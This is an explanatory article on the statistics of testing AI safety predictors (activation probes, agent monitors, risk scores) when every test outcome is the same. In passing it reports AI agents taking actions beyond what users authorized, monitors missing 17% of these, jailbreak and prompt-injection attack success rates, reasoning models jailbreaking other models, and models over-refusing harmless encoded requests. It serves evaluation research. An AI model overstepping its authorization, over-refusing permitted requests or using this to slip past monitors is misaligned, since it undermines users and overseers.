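# Statistical inference for safety predictors when every test outcome is the same

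## Why testing a safety predictor takes both failures and non-failures

A safety predictor is a score or flag that people use to tell in advance which prompts, runs or models will end in a safety failure, such as harmful output from a chatbot or a destructive command from a coding agent. To find out whether it works, developers compare its values on cases that ended in a failure with its values on cases that did not. Sometimes a test set contains only one kind of case. A red team, whose job is to break a model, may report only the attacks that worked, and a well-behaved agent may complete hundreds of test runs without a safety failure. Test sets in which every outcome is a failure, or none is, are called single-class data. Most of what an analyst can learn from them follows from a count of pairs and a short calculation with logistic regression.

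### Probes, monitors and risk scores

A probe is a small classifier fitted to a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) fitted one to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They sent the models harmful requests, recorded the activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning, and used logistic regression to predict whether the final answer would be safe (a refusal) or unsafe. The probe did better than every method that used the text of the reasoning, including human readers, and it worked before the reasoning was complete.

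A monitor checks an agent's actions as it runs. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the monitor is a classifier that reviews shell commands and other risky actions before they execute and blocks the ones it flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports two error rates for this classifier. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work, and it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. Measuring each rate required a separate set of cases. The set of dangerous actions was small because an agent has to attempt such an action in a real session, and someone has to capture and label it.

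A pre-deployment risk score applies to a whole model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimate, before any training is run, the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a failure mode such as deception or sycophancy. They use a logistic regression on four signals, including how often the failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs and an AI auditor's rating of how coherently the data push toward it. About 22% of their 426 test cases were positive.

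### Flags against outcomes

A failure is the unsafe outcome that the predictor is supposed to anticipate. It gets the code 1 and counts as the positive class; a non-failure gets the code 0. If the predictor gives a flag, every test case falls into one of four cells:

| | Failure (1) | Non-failure (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | a | b |
| No flag | c | d |

Recall is the share of failures that the predictor flags, a/(a + c). The false alarm rate is the share of non-failures that it flags, b/(b + d). Precision is the share of flagged cases that fail, a/(a + b). Recall is calculated only from failures and the false alarm rate only from non-failures. Precision uses both, so it depends on how common failures are in the test set. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, so its recall was 83%. Conventions vary, so readers have to check which outcome a paper treats as positive. Chan and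 colleagues use the safe answer, so their precision and recall describe how well the probe finds refusals.

Many predictors give a score, which becomes a flag only when someone chooses a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure, with ties counting half. Statisticians call the ability to rank failures above non-failures discrimination. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The forecaster of Chen and colleagues reaches 0.801. A predictor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a strict threshold. The best probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on its development datasets, but it detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false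 alarm rate of 1%.

A safety predictor has to be tested against what the model actually did. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested an internal score that ranks harmful requests above benign ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.936. They then disguised 100 harmful requests with jailbreak wrappers and sent them to a Llama model, which produced harmful output in 27 cases. Pairing each of these with each of the other 73 gives 27 × 73 = 1,971 comparisons. The AUROC for this outcome was 0.220, so the attacks that worked mostly had lower scores than those that did not. A tester who used harmful requests as a stand-in for harmful output would have missed this reversal, as would one who looked only at the 27 successful attacks.

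### Two test sets with a single outcome

Two invented examples illustrate the point. In Example A, a red team sends 60 prompts to a model, and all 60 produce harmful output. A safety predictor had flagged 50 of the 60 beforehand. In Example B, an agent works through 30 scenarios 10 times each, for a total of 300 runs. None of the runs ends in failure, and the predictor flagged 15 of them.

| | A: failures | A: non-failures | B: failures | B: non-failures |
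|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 50 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| No flag | 10 | 0 | 0 | 285 |
| Total | 60 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

In Example A, recall is 50/60, or about 83%, and the false alarm rate is undefined (0/0). In Example B, recall is undefined (0/0), and the false alarm rate is 15/300, or 5%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study with 1,053 paid testers in which a research vendor replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, a recall of 89%, but the study can't provide a false alarm rate because every one of those commands was dangerous. It also reports a separate evaluation in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios, where planted text tries to hijack the agent, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested, while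 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its own automatic review. The same scenarios therefore produced both outcomes on GPT-5.6 Sol but only one on the Claude models.

The 83% recall in Example A does not show whether the predictor is better than chance. A predictor that rolled a die for each prompt and flagged the prompt on any roll from one to five would be expected to produce exactly the table above. So would an excellent predictor that flags 83% of the prompts that lead to harmful output and 1% of those that do not. Only prompts that do not lead to harmful output could distinguish these two predictors, and Example A has none.

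### Counting the pairs

Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, writes AUROC as a count over pairs of one failure and one non-failure. With m failures and k non-failures, there are m × k pairs. Each pair gets 1 point if the failure has the higher score, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise, and AUROC is the total divided by m × k. This product is 60 × 0 in Example A and 0 × 300 in Example B, so neither example has any pairs to score and the calculation divides by zero. Byrne remarks that AUROC is "not properly defined" when all outcomes are identical, and sets it to 1/2 for convenience. That value is only a convention, so it isn't evidence that the predictor ranks at chance.

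Collecting more successful attacks does not help, because 6,000 successful attacks and no harmless outcomes still make zero pairs. Adding one harmless outcome to Example A would make 60 pairs, but all 60 would share that single non-failure, so the result would depend on that one prompt's score.

For a plain flag the count reduces to a formula:

AUROC = ½ × (1 + recall − false alarm rate)

The predictor in Example A has a recall of 83%, but its false alarm rate is unknown, so its AUROC could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.92. In Example B, the false alarm rate is 5% and recall is unknown, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.475 to 0.975. Both ranges leave out sampling error in the observed rate, which would widen them.

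Repeated runs, as in Example B, complicate the comparison because an analyst can compare runs of the same scenario or runs of different ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, as a score. The 10 failures and 10 successes form 100 failure-success pairs. The failure has the higher score in 81 pairs and the lower score in 1. The other 18 pairs, which are those within a task, are ties and count as half, so AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. The predictor can identify the harder task but not which runs of a task will fail, so its AUROC within either task is exactly 0.5.

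Only tasks with both failures and non-failures contribute to the within-task figure. None of the 30 scenarios in Example B has both, and there are no pairs of a failure and a non-failure across scenarios either. If one run had failed, it would have formed 299 pairs, 9 with runs of the same scenario and 290 with runs of other scenarios. The 9 are the relevant pairs for an operator who wants to stop a bad run while it is under way.

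### The likelihood is flat in the slope

One might hope that a regression model would get round the shortage of pairs. Logistic regression, the usual model for a yes-or-no outcome, ties the probability of failure pᵢ in case i to the predictor's value xᵢ through the log-odds:

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = α + βxᵢ

The intercept α sets the overall level. The slope β is the change in the log-odds of failure for each unit of the predictor; it is positive if higher scores go with more failures and zero if the score makes no difference. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the α and β that make the observed outcomes most probable. The log of that probability, in the form that Kosmidis and Firth (2020), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, give for the general case, is here

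ℓ(α, β) = Σ yᵢ(α + βxᵢ) − Σ log(1 + exp(α + βxᵢ))

where yᵢ is the outcome. Now set every yᵢ to 1. The two sums combine into

ℓ(α, β) = −Σ log(1 + exp(−(α + βxᵢ)))

Pick any slope at all and let the intercept grow. Each exponential shrinks toward zero, each logarithm follows it, and ℓ climbs toward 0, which corresponds to a likelihood of 1. No model can do better than that. For Example A, with x = 1 for a flagged prompt and x = 0 for an unflagged one, the likelihoods come out as follows:

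| Slope β | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.08 | 0.983 | above 0.999999 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.997 | above 0.999999 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.999 | above 0.999999 |

A slope of −2 would mean that flagged prompts are *less* likely to produce harm. With the intercept held at 5, the positive slope appears to fit the data better, but this advantage depends on the choice of intercept and disappears as the intercept rises. The best attainable likelihood is 1 for every slope, so the curve of best attainable likelihood against slope is a horizontal line. The same happens in Example B as the intercept goes to minus infinity.

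The slope can't be estimated from failures alone, as the two-by-two table shows. For a flag, the slope is the log-odds of failure among flagged cases minus the log-odds among unflagged cases. In Example A, all 50 flagged cases and all 10 unflagged cases failed, so both log-odds are infinite and their difference is undefined. The slope is also the log of the odds ratio, which is the odds of a flag among failures divided by the odds of a flag among non-failures. The odds among failures are 50/10 = 5, but the odds among non-failures are unknown because the test produced none. The slope would be 0 if the predictor flags 83% of non-failures and 6.2 if it flags 1% of them.

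*Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession* (Geyer, 2009) covers the general case, where the likelihood keeps rising as the coefficients go to infinity in some direction. In its worked example, the fitted model gives probability zero to any data other than the data observed. Likewise, the limiting model for Example A has every prompt failing with certainty, whether or not it was flagged. Single-class data are an extreme case of a problem called separation. A penalty can produce finite estimates from such data, but those estimates then rely on the penalty for information that the outcomes don't provide.

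Ordinary linear regression hides the problem by returning an estimate anyway. When every outcome equals 1, it fits a horizontal line with a slope of exactly 0, which looks like evidence that the predictor is useless. Beck (2018), in *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effect*, examines this problem in grouped data where each group has its own intercept. Logistic regression drops the groups whose outcomes are all zeros or all ones. Linear regression keeps them, gives each a slope of zero, and averages those zeros with the slopes from the groups with both outcomes. Beck concludes that a fair comparison of the two methods should use only groups in which the outcome varies.

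### Failure rates, ranking and calibration

We can estimate how often a system fails without a predictor, even when every test has the same outcome. For example, 60 failures in 60 prompts or none in 300 runs limit the plausible failure rate under the test conditions, provided that nobody chose the cases by their outcome.

Discrimination is how well a predictor ranks failures above non-failures. It can't be measured from test results that are all the same, because they give either recall (if all are failures) or the false alarm rate (if none are), and discrimination depends on both.

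Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A predictor can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. It ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but overestimated the risk for patients whose predicted probability was above 20%. Conversely, a forecaster that assigned 22% to every case in the test set of Chen and colleagues would be right on average but could not rank the cases. Single-class data can partly test calibration. An average prediction of 30% for the 60 prompts in Example A would be far too low, but no analysis of those prompts could show whether prompts with a prediction of 80% fail more often than prompts with a prediction of 20%.

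## Checking why every outcome is the same

Sixty harmful outputs from 60 prompts can have several explanations. The model may fail on almost every prompt, or it may fail on most prompts and have failed on all 60 by chance. The grader may call harmless output harmful, or the red team may have kept only the prompts that worked. The remedy depends on the explanation. The analyst needs more cases of the same kind if the result was due to chance, new labels if the grader was wrong, and the missing cases if the red team left some out. The analyst needs to change the test only if the failure rate really is close to 0% or 100%. Chance is the easiest explanation to check because it takes only a calculator.

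### Luck

If each case fails independently with probability p, a sample of n cases has a single outcome with probability

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that every case fails and the second is the chance that none does.

| True failure rate | 10 cases | 60 cases | 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 10% | 35% | 0.2% | below 0.001% |
| 97% or 3% | 74% | 16% | 0.01% |
| 99% or 1% | 90% | 55% | 5% |

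A model that fails on 97% of prompts would produce the result in Example A, 60 failures out of 60, about one time in six. Testing that model on another 60 prompts from the same source would have an 84% chance of producing at least one non-failure.

The formula assumes independent cases, but the 300 runs in Example B come from only 30 scenarios. If the true failure rate is 3% and each run fails independently, the probability of 300 clean runs is 0.01%. If instead 3% of scenarios always fail and the others never do, only the number of scenarios matters, and the probability of 30 clean scenarios is 40%. In that case the tester needs new scenarios, because repeating the old ones would give no new information.

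### The cut-off

Many graders return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it counts as a failure. If all the scores fall on one side of that threshold, the labels are identical even though the scores differ. A histogram of the scores shows whether this has happened, and the remedy is to analyze the scores instead of the labels.

Labels can also depend on whether a score exactly at the cut-off counts as a success. Luo and colleagues graded responses with a rubric that gives zero for a refusal and otherwise combines ratings of how convincing and how specific the answer is. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a successful attack, and 12.6% of the harmful items scored exactly 0.5. Changing the rule to "above 0.5" would relabel those items as failures. The same rubric gave 0.875 to a response that plainly declined to write a sexist email, because the grader had not recorded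 the refusal. Moving the cut-off would not fix that error, which was in the grading.

### The judge

The grader is often a language model, known as a judge, that reads each output and decides whether it is harmful. Let t be the share of real failures that the judge labels as failures, and f the share of non-failures that it also labels as failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the failure rate that a tester should then expect to observe:

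expected observed rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

If a model fails on 80% of prompts and the judge labels 99% of failures and 90% of non-failures as failures (t = 0.99, f = 0.90), the expected observed failure rate is 97.2%. The probability that all 60 of 60 labels are failures is then 18%, compared with about 1 in 650,000 for a perfect judge. Missed failures can produce a result like Example B. If 2% of runs fail but the judge detects only a tenth of those failures, the probability of 300 clean labels is 55%, compared with 0.2% for a perfect judge.

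*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the output of real attacks. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used five attack methods on four open-weight models. People then rated 6,642 outputs that a judge called StrongREJECT had labelled harmful, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. They agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.) If the labels in Example A came from a judge with that record, only about 13 of the 60 outputs would be real failures. With the other 47 as non-failures, the test set would have 13 × 47 = 611 usable pairs.

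The researchers also tried four other judges on 2,746 of these outputs, balanced between harmful and harmless, and average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. On attacks against Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of one judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. Voting among the judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them disagreed with the human labels. These figures probably understate how well judges do on ordinary output, because StrongREJECT had already wrongly scored every harmless example as harmful. The study also has no human labels for outputs that StrongREJECT scored as safe, so it gives more reason to doubt uniform failures than uniform passes.

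Small choices in the grading setup can greatly change the measured rate of harmful outcomes. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), two judges assessed the same scenarios for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One found harmful outcomes in 46.0% of them and the other in 23.6%. The rate was 50.0% if either judge's verdict was enough and 19.6% if both had to agree. In *SoK* (2025), the share of a set of saved outputs that HarmBench's judge labelled harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points depending on whether the judge was given the original harmful request or the disguised version sent to the model.

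A tester can check a judge on cases whose correct label is certain. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a jailbreak judge on responses to harmless plain-text requests, which contained no attack. The judge labeled 61% to 70% of the responses successful jailbreaks. They also gave a refusal judge 1,500 texts that only repeated an encoded prompt, and it labeled all of them refusals. Its instructions said to count such echoes as refusals, so a model that only repeats its input is scored as safe.

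After these controls, someone should read the outputs. Sixty outputs are few enough to read in full. For Example B, they should read a random sample of all 300 runs, not just the 15 that the predictor flagged, because reading only flagged runs can't reveal failures that the predictor missed. Once the judge's error rates are known, they can also be used to correct an estimated failure rate.

### Selection and early stopping

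A red team that reports only successful attacks has left out the attacks that failed. Other kinds of selection are harder to notice. A model can refuse some harmful prompts and answer others, but every outcome will be the same if the tester labels the prompts instead of the model's responses. Hua and West (2026), in *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, asked eight vision-language models to judge images in which small characters form an offensive word. Every image counts as harmful, so the study can report recall but not a false alarm rate.

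Labels on inputs can also be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published jailbreak study. They judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

Early stopping also creates uniform outcomes. Many attacks try each prompt repeatedly, and the prompt counts as broken after one success. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a real comparison that used 392 responses per prompt for one attack and only one for the other. In their own experiment, they sent 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature, which makes responses more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the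 prompts.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the Best-of-N attack can use 10,000 tries per request. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless responses. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several outputs that the judge flags as harmful for each request instead of stopping at the first.

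Pooling over models has a similar effect to pooling over tries. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models try to talk nine target models into fulfilling 70 harmful requests, in conversations of ten turns. Judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as success. The overall success rate was 97.14%, or 68 of 70 requests, where a request counted if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded. The rate for individual targets ran from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Testing a predictor on the pooled result would give 68 × 2 = 136 pairs of a failure and a non-failure, while testing it on GPT-4o alone, which fulfilled 43 of the 70 requests, would give 43 × 27 = 1,161.

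In all these cases, the remedy is to analyze the full log of attempts. If the attackers kept every attempt, the analyst can treat each one as a case, and the unsuccessful attempts are the missing non-failures. If they kept only the successes, someone has to run the attacks again.

### A real floor or ceiling

Sometimes the failure rate really is so close to 0% or 100% that outcomes hardly vary. This is called saturation, and more cases of the same kind will not help much. The tester has to make the test easier or harder, use another model, or measure the outcome more finely. Switching to GPT-5.6 Sol was enough to produce both outcomes in Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection scenarios.

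It can be hard to tell what a ceiling means. Zhang and colleagues sent four small models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, first in plain text and then with Latin letters replaced by Cyrillic lookalikes. The share of requests that each model refused was as follows:

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, plain | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
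| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

All four models refused encoded harmful requests at rates from 0.91 to 0.99, so they look about equally safe on those requests alone. The harmless requests show that Llama was refusing everything in that format, while Qwen still told most of the requests apart. The format includes a sentence announcing that the request is encoded. In a further run, the researchers put that sentence in front of ordinary text, and Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 0.10 to 0.83. A large part of Llama's high refusal rate on encoded requests therefore came from the announcement rather than the altered letters.

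Zhang and colleagues leave two explanations of the overall pattern open. The encoding may make models treat harmful and harmless requests alike, which they call equalization. Or refusal of harmful requests may have reached its maximum while refusal of harmless ones climbs toward it, which they call saturation. The data fit both explanations, since the rates are so close to 1 and each condition has 100 prompts. To decide between them, the researchers would need a model that refuses encoded harmful requests much less often, or a graded measure of refusal.

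The study by Hua and West shows how a floor effect can make a regression fail. To test how resolution affects detection, they drew 20 English and 20 Chinese words in eight styles and at ten resolutions, which gives 400 images for each combination of model and style. Mistral-Small detected nothing at any resolution when the drawing consisted of capital letters or of positive English words. The trend test was undefined for those two of the 64 combinations because the outcome never varied. The logistic regression failed to converge for both, and for a third combination in which the drawing consisted of lines of poetry. A single detection at the highest resolution would produce that third combination's trend statistic, 1.57, and would also make the fitted slope infinite.

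Other models detected some of the same images, so it was possible to read them. But the scoring may partly explain the floor. A model got credit only if it called the image's emotional tone negative, and Hua and West acknowledge that a model could read the word and still call the image neutral.

### Single-class groups inside a mixed data set

A data set with plenty of failures and non-failures can still consist of single-class groups. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks ten times each:

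| Task | Failures | Non-failures | Same-task pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| All | 15 | 15 | 25 |

The 15 failures and 15 non-failures form 225 pairs, of which 25 compare runs of the same task and 200 compare runs of different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues write the pooled AUROC as a weighted average of the two kinds:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

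Here w, the share of same-task pairs, is 25/225, or 11%. We can compare a predictor that uses only the difficulty of each task, like the one in the earlier example of two programming tasks, with a predictor that ranks runs of the same task perfectly but ranks runs of different tasks at chance level.

| Pairs | Number | Knows only the task | Knows only the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
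| Different tasks | 200 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 225 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

An operator who wants to stop bad runs needs the second predictor, but the first has the higher pooled AUROC. Without task 2, the first predictor's pooled AUROC would be 1, even though all runs within each remaining task would have the same outcome and we could not tell from the data whether the predictor recognizes a failing run.

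Groups like these are common. In the agent data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, only 22% to 41% of model-task combinations had both outcomes. Some of the rest had only one outcome by chance. A task that fails 90% of the time has a 27% chance of showing both outcomes in three runs and a 65% chance in ten. Same-task pairs made up less than 0.07% of all pairs in these collections, so the pooled AUROC was almost entirely a comparison between tasks.

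In one collection, a score based only on each task's failure rate had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Before the agent had taken any action, EarlyEval, a published monitor, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72, but only 0.5 within tasks. Early in a run, monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks. The signal grew as runs went on, and one predictor reached 0.65 within tasks after 20 turns. In a simulation on recorded runs, stopping runs early was worthwhile only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

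Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. He rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts from the first four tokens (word fragments) whether a model's final answer will be correct. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its within-problem AUROC was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough of both outcomes. A further check found some real signal about individual attempts, mostly in three problems where failures were rare. In a separate set of 192,315 answers, predicting whether each answer was correct from the success rate of the problem's other attempts gave an AUROC of 0.873, without using the answer itself. Many published tests use one attempt per problem, which makes w equal to zero, so their pooled AUROC cannot show whether a probe has learned anything about the attempt.

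Bulut also warns against leaving out the current run when computing a task's failure rate, which analysts often do so that the run's own outcome cannot leak into its score. In a task with five failures in ten runs, a failed run then gets a score of 4/9 and a successful run gets 5/9. Every success scores higher than every failure, so the within-task AUROC is 0 purely because of the arithmetic. Giving all runs of a task the same rate raises it to 0.5.

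Both papers deal with failed tasks and wrong answers, but *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) reports a similar effect for safety labels. Its classifiers predicted from the prompt alone whether a response was safe. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of labeled responses, their AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.83. When each safe response was paired with an unsafe response to the same prompt, the AUROC fell to exactly 0.5. A tester can compare any safety predictor with a baseline that uses only the prompt or the task. If the baseline does as well on pooled data, the predictor's pooled AUROC is no evidence that it can tell a bad run from a good one.

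## Choosing metrics when nearly all outcomes are the same

Some test sets pass all of these checks even though all or nearly all of their outcomes are the same. Evaluation scripts often return metrics for them anyway, and several of the values look excellent. The table gives the usual metrics for the two examples. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the flag and the outcome agree. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2a/(2a + b + c) in the notation of the two-by-two table.

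| Metric | Example A (all failures) | Example B (no failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50/60 = 0.83 | 0/0 |
| False alarm rate | 0/0 | 15/300 = 0.05 |
| Precision | 50/50 = 1 | 0/15 = 0 |
| Average precision | 1 | 0/0 |
| F1 | 100/110 = 0.91 | 0/15 = 0 |
| AUROC | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Recall in Example A and the false alarm rate in Example B are still usable, and accuracy adds no further information. The most misleading entry is the average precision of 1. If every case is a failure, no flag can be a false alarm, so precision is 1 at every threshold. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks where failures appear, so it is also 1 whatever the scores are, even if they are random or have their signs reversed.

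When no run fails, precision and F1 are 0 for any predictor that flags at least one run. A predictor with one false alarm therefore gets the same F1 as one with 300, and both metrics are undefined (0/0) for a predictor that correctly flags nothing.

### How well a bad ranking can score

A few non-failures make average precision meaningful in principle, but it stays high even for terrible predictors. Suppose a share q of the cases are failures and the predictor gives every non-failure a higher score than every failure. A tester who works down this ranking flags all the non-failures first, which are a share 1 − q of the test set. To reach recall r, the tester then has to flag a further share qr, all of them failures. Precision at that point is

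qr / (1 − q + qr) = 1 − (1 − q) / (1 − q + qr)

Averaging this over r from 0 to 1 gives the lowest average precision that any predictor can have:

minimum average precision = 1 + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) / q

Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, derived this formula and describe the minimum as area that every algorithm gets "for free". The minimum depends only on q, and a random ranking does better than it. Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013), in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*, calculated that a random score has an average precision of q, while its AUROC is 1/2 for any q.

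| Failure share q | Average precision, worst ranking | Average precision, random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An average precision of 0.95 is therefore outstanding if 10% of cases fail, no better than guessing if 95% fail, and the worst possible score if 99% fail. Removing non-failures from a test set also raises the score, even though the predictor is unchanged. Boyd and colleagues note that raising the failure rate q from 0.01 to 0.5 in this way adds about 0.3 to the minimum possible average precision. A red team that discards most of its unsuccessful attacks likewise raises the average precision of every predictor tested on its data.

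In a finite test set, the integral becomes a sum over the failures. Take 19 failures and one non-failure, with the non-failure ranked first. The first failure is then at rank 2, where precision is 1/2, the second is at rank 3, where precision is 2/3, and so on:

average precision = (1/19) × (1/2 + 2/3 + … + 19/20) = 0.86

AUROC is 0, because the non-failure outranks the failure in all 19 pairs. The next table moves the non-failure down the ranking.

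| Rank of the non-failure | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest score) | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 20 (lowest score) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

AUROC covers its whole range, while average precision stays between 0.86 and 1. Each step down adds 1/19, or 0.053, to AUROC. The step from first to second place adds 0.026 to average precision, but the step from 19th to 20th adds only 0.003. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove the general rule. Swapping a neighboring pair that is in the wrong order always improves AUROC by the same amount, but it improves average precision more if the pair is near the top. (AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates.)

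### Comparing average precision with chance

The chance level of average precision is q, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing q. One common remedy is to divide average precision by q. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses this ratio, where values above one mean the model ranks better than guessing. *MIRROR* (2026), which tests a classifier for 14 findings on chest X-rays, reports ratios from 1.6 for fibrosis to 6.8 for an enlarged heart, which had a prevalence of 2.7% and an average precision of 0.184. The classifier never flagged an enlarged heart at the default threshold of 0.5, so its precision was undefined and its recall was zero, but the ratio still showed that it ranked cases better than chance.

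The ratio can't exceed 1/q, however. A value of 6.8 is impossible once more than 15% of cases are positive, and at q = 95% a perfect predictor gets 1.05. Two other scales avoid this ceiling:

- Su and colleagues use (average precision − q)/(1 − q), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.
- Boyd and colleagues use (average precision − minimum)/(1 − minimum), which is 0 for the worst ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

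Boyd and colleagues object that a scale based on chance gives negative scores to predictors that do worse than guessing, and that its lower limit changes with q. In the example with 19 failures, the worst ranking scores −1.7 on Su and colleagues' chance-based scale. But on Boyd and colleagues' scale, the score for guessing changes with q instead, from 0.28 at q = 50% to 0.68 at q = 95%. Su and colleagues' scale is therefore better for judging whether a safety predictor beats chance. Both scales are undefined (0/0) when every case is a failure.

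Near saturation, the analyst can also make non-failures the positive class and reverse the scores. The worst ranking of the 20 cases then puts the non-failure last, and average precision is 1/20, or 0.05, instead of 0.86. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) similarly treats false alarms as the positive class in a set of 4,054 alarms from two monitors of AI agents, of which 638, or 16%, were false. The monitors' scores had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.170 and an AUROC of 0.494, so they were almost useless for picking out the false alarms. If the genuine alarms had been the positive class, guessing would have given an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.84, which could have been mistaken for good performance.

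Reversing the classes makes a poor ranking visible, but the test set still has only one non-failure. Reversing them also doesn't help with single-class data. In Example A, the positive class would be empty, and average precision would change from 1 to 0/0, which is undefined.

### When precision-recall curves are the right choice

Many researchers prefer precision-recall curves for unbalanced data, and for rare failures they have a good reason. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, writes precision in a form equivalent to

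precision = q × recall / (q × recall + (1 − q) × false alarm rate)

Suppose a monitor has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and one agent run in 1,000 ends in failure. In 100,000 runs, the monitor flags 80 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 non-failures. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only 7.4%, so someone who reviews the flags will spend most of the time on harmless runs. The flag's AUROC of 0.895 does not reflect this problem, because AUROC does not depend on the failure rate q. Precision is useful here because it changes with q.

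If 95% of runs fail instead, the same monitor has a precision of 99.9%. But a monitor that flags 80% of all runs at random has a precision of 95%, so precision barely distinguishes a good monitor from a useless one. The usual advice about unbalanced data assumes that the positive class is rare, but in safety testing failures can be the common class, as when a strong attack is used on a weak model.

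McDermott and colleagues question the advice even for rare positives. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found that authors often assert the superiority of precision-recall curves without a citation, or cite papers that do not argue for it. Their own comparison rests on two formulas. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen failure, used as a threshold. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of [false alarm rate at t]

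average precision = 1 − (1 − q) × average of [false alarm rate at t / share of all cases flagged at t]

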